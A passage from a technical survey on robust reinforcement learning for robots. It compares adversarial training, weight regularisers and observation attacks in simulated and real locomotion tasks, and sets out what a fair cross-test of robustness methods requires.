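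Several results from Tessler and colleagues suggest that robust training does more than prepare an agent for changes its adversary could have produced. It improved performance even when the robot had not changed. The PR-MDP version also beat the baseline without any added exploration noise, which suggests that the adversary's interruptions helped the agent explore. In another experiment, the agent collected data alone but still trained against the adversary. The NR-MDP version kept most of its gain, so that part of the gain came from the training objective itself. The PR-MDP version also needed the adversary to act during data collection.

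Other regularisers do not reliably produce the same gains. In their paper on robots with uncertain friction and mass, Zhang and colleagues trained policies in an unchanged simulator and tested them over ranges of physical parameters. They compared six methods, including L1 and L2 penalties on the value network's weights. The table shows average ranks across the changed parameters of three tasks, where 1 is best.

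| Method | Cart-pole swing-up | Walker, standing | Quadruped, walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 4.5 | 2.5 | 5.25 |
| L1 penalty on weights | 5.75 | 4.75 | 3.5 |
| L2 penalty on weights | 3.75 | 4.25 | 3 |
| Uncertainty set shaped by the value function | 1.25 | 2.25 | 1.25 |

The weight penalties hurt performance on the walker and improved it on the quadruped. The best method overall assumes larger parameter errors where they would change the value most, but it was not best in every test. When the walker's joint damping changed, it earned 515 and the policy without regularisation earned 607, although the uncertainty in both numbers is above 100.

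The same paper builds on a result that makes the two explanations less different than they seem. For some uncertainty sets, the worst case over kernels equals the ordinary Bellman equation with a penalty on the values. If the set is a ball in the L1 norm, the penalty is a constant times the largest absolute value of any state. In the machine, with a constant of 0.09, the matching policy's value in either running mode satisfies

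V = 1 + 0.9V − 0.09V,

which gives 5.263, the same as for 10% contamination. A regulariser of this kind comes with its own set of kernels, and one can ask whether a test environment belongs to it. A penalty on network weights has no such set in general.

Randomness in the policy is another candidate for a shared effect. SAC adds a bonus for random behaviour, and Eysenbach and Levine proved that this bonus gives some robustness to changes in dynamics and rewards. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, attacked the observations of SAC policies that had no robust training. On Hopper, the reward fell only from 3,199 to 2,979 under the worst attack. On three other robots it collapsed:

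| Robot | No attack | Worst observation attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,199 | 2,979 |
| Walker2d | 5,866 | 337 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,985 | −51 |
| Ant | 6,583 | −1,953 |

If the bonus has a protective effect that extends to false observations, it depends heavily on the task.

Overall, the experiments support a regularising effect for moderate changes in mass, but there is no guarantee of it. Ding and colleagues studied a different type of change, for which training against false states brought no gain on average.

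### Noise as a stand-in for a changed environment

Some experiments simulate a changed kernel by adding noise to states or actions, which makes it hard to tell which adversary they test. One example is the method of Wang and colleagues, whose divergence sets appear in the first table of this section. During training, the method draws several possible next states from the simulator and picks one, favouring those with low value. The agent thus learns in a pessimistic version of the environment and can use any ordinary learning algorithm.

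They tested the resulting policies on Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, with Gaussian noise added to each next state. On three walking tasks they added the noise to the action instead, because noise on the state could put the robot into a physically impossible position. They kept the noise level fixed in training and varied it in testing. In both cases their policies lost less reward than the baseline as the noise moved away from its training level, although on the running task they earned less than the baseline when the noise stayed at that level.

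Wang and colleagues describe this as "(observation or action) noise" and treat both as changes to the kernel. That is formally correct for their tests, because noise in the true next state alters the kernel directly and one kernel reproduces random action noise for every policy. But neither test includes false readings. In the machine, an experimenter could describe either of two cases as 20% noise on the state. If the mode switches after 20% of safe presses and the indicator shows the new mode correctly, the matching policy keeps its value of 10. If only the indicator switches, the value is 3.571.

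Action noise also tests only disturbances that the motors could produce, and a shifted noise level may lie inside the uncertainty set used in training. Suppose the noise on one motor has standard deviation σ in training and the test shifts its mean by d. The KL divergence between the training and test kernels is then at most d²/(2σ²), or 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation, so a KL uncertainty set of that radius contains the test environment. Success on this test is therefore weaker evidence of transfer than success with a longer pole or stiffer joints. Wang and colleagues tested those changes too, and their method generally did better than the baseline there as well.

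The labels can also mislead in the other direction. In their experiments, Ding and colleagues represent robust MDPs with a method that adds Gaussian noise to states. Its low average of 0.31 is evidence about training with noisy states, but little evidence about policies that solve a robust MDP for a well-chosen set of kernels.

Nakanishi and colleagues note that one can interpret false observations as a change in the dynamics the agent perceives, since the agent cannot tell a false state from a true one. They do not compare their method with methods for action or transition robustness, because those rest on different settings and assumptions. This is reasonable for a paper about observations, but it leaves open whether robustness to one kind of adversary carries over to another.

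Real robots face a mix of the three kinds of disturbance. Zhang and colleagues also trained policies for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, in simulation only, and ran 50 trials of each on the real robot. The policy trained for uncertain parameters could still stand, while the one without this training could not. Both walked much worse than in simulation. The real robot's physical parameters differed from the simulated ones, and its estimates of position and velocity were noisy and delayed. The training helped in practice, but we can't tell from this experiment whether it helped against the changed dynamics or the noisy, delayed estimates.

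### What a fair comparison has to fix

A fair cross-test needs adversaries of comparable strength, but their strengths come in different units. The α of a PR-MDP is a probability, while the range ε of a false reading is a distance in sensor units. One option is to set each adversary's strength so that it lowers the return of some reference policy by the same amount. In the machine, glitches, replaced presses and contamination at 10% each lower the matching policy's return by 4.737. This doesn't work with every reference policy, though. Glitches of any strength leave the return of a policy that presses c at once unchanged, so no setting would make the adversaries equal. Testing each policy over a range of strengths avoids relying on one calibration.

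A robustness score also has to show how much reward is left after an attack. Li and colleagues measure robustness by the share of reward that an attack removes. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, their adversarially trained policy lost less than 4% under the worst attack. But it earned only 1,709 without an attack, compared with 5,381 for an ordinarily trained policy. The mismatching policy on the machine is an extreme case, since it loses nothing to any of the adversaries because its value is already 1.

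A comparison must give the adversary the same information in training and testing, or account for the difference. Altered masses and random noise do not respond to the policy, so tests that use them measure performance under particular disturbances, not worst-case performance. If a random button replaces the operator's press with probability 0.1, half of the replacements are harmless, and the matching policy is worth 6.897, compared with 5.263 when an adversary chooses the replacement.

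An attacker that is free to choose may still choose badly, which can make a policy look more robust than it is. Nakanishi and colleagues attacked the same Walker2d policy twice, with the same limit on false readings. They had trained the policy with PPO, another standard learning method, and a penalty for responding differently to neighbouring states. It earned 4,323 without an attack. An attacker trained with PPO lowered this to 4,101, while one trained with SAC lowered it to 293. With only the first attacker, the policy would have appeared almost immune even to the kind of adversary it was trained to resist. A cross-test therefore needs several strong attackers of each kind to support a claim that a policy is robust.

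The timing of an attack can change the result just as much. McMahan and colleagues note that an attacker could change the state either before the agent observes it or after the agent chooses its action, and they study the first case in detail. If an attacker switches the machine between x and y before the operator looks at the indicator, the matching policy keeps its value of 10. If the switch comes after the operator has decided but before the press takes effect, the press is wrong and the value is 1. The later switch has the same effect as a false reading, even though the indicator was correct when the operator looked.

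Finally, the designer must choose the training settings without using the test environment, as Tessler and colleagues did for every robot except Hopper. To separate the two explanations, the comparison should include a policy trained with an ordinary regulariser and no adversary, and test environments both inside the training set and provably outside it. If the gains appear only inside the set, the kernel reduction explains them. If they also appear outside it and the regularised policy makes them too, the adversary was not needed.
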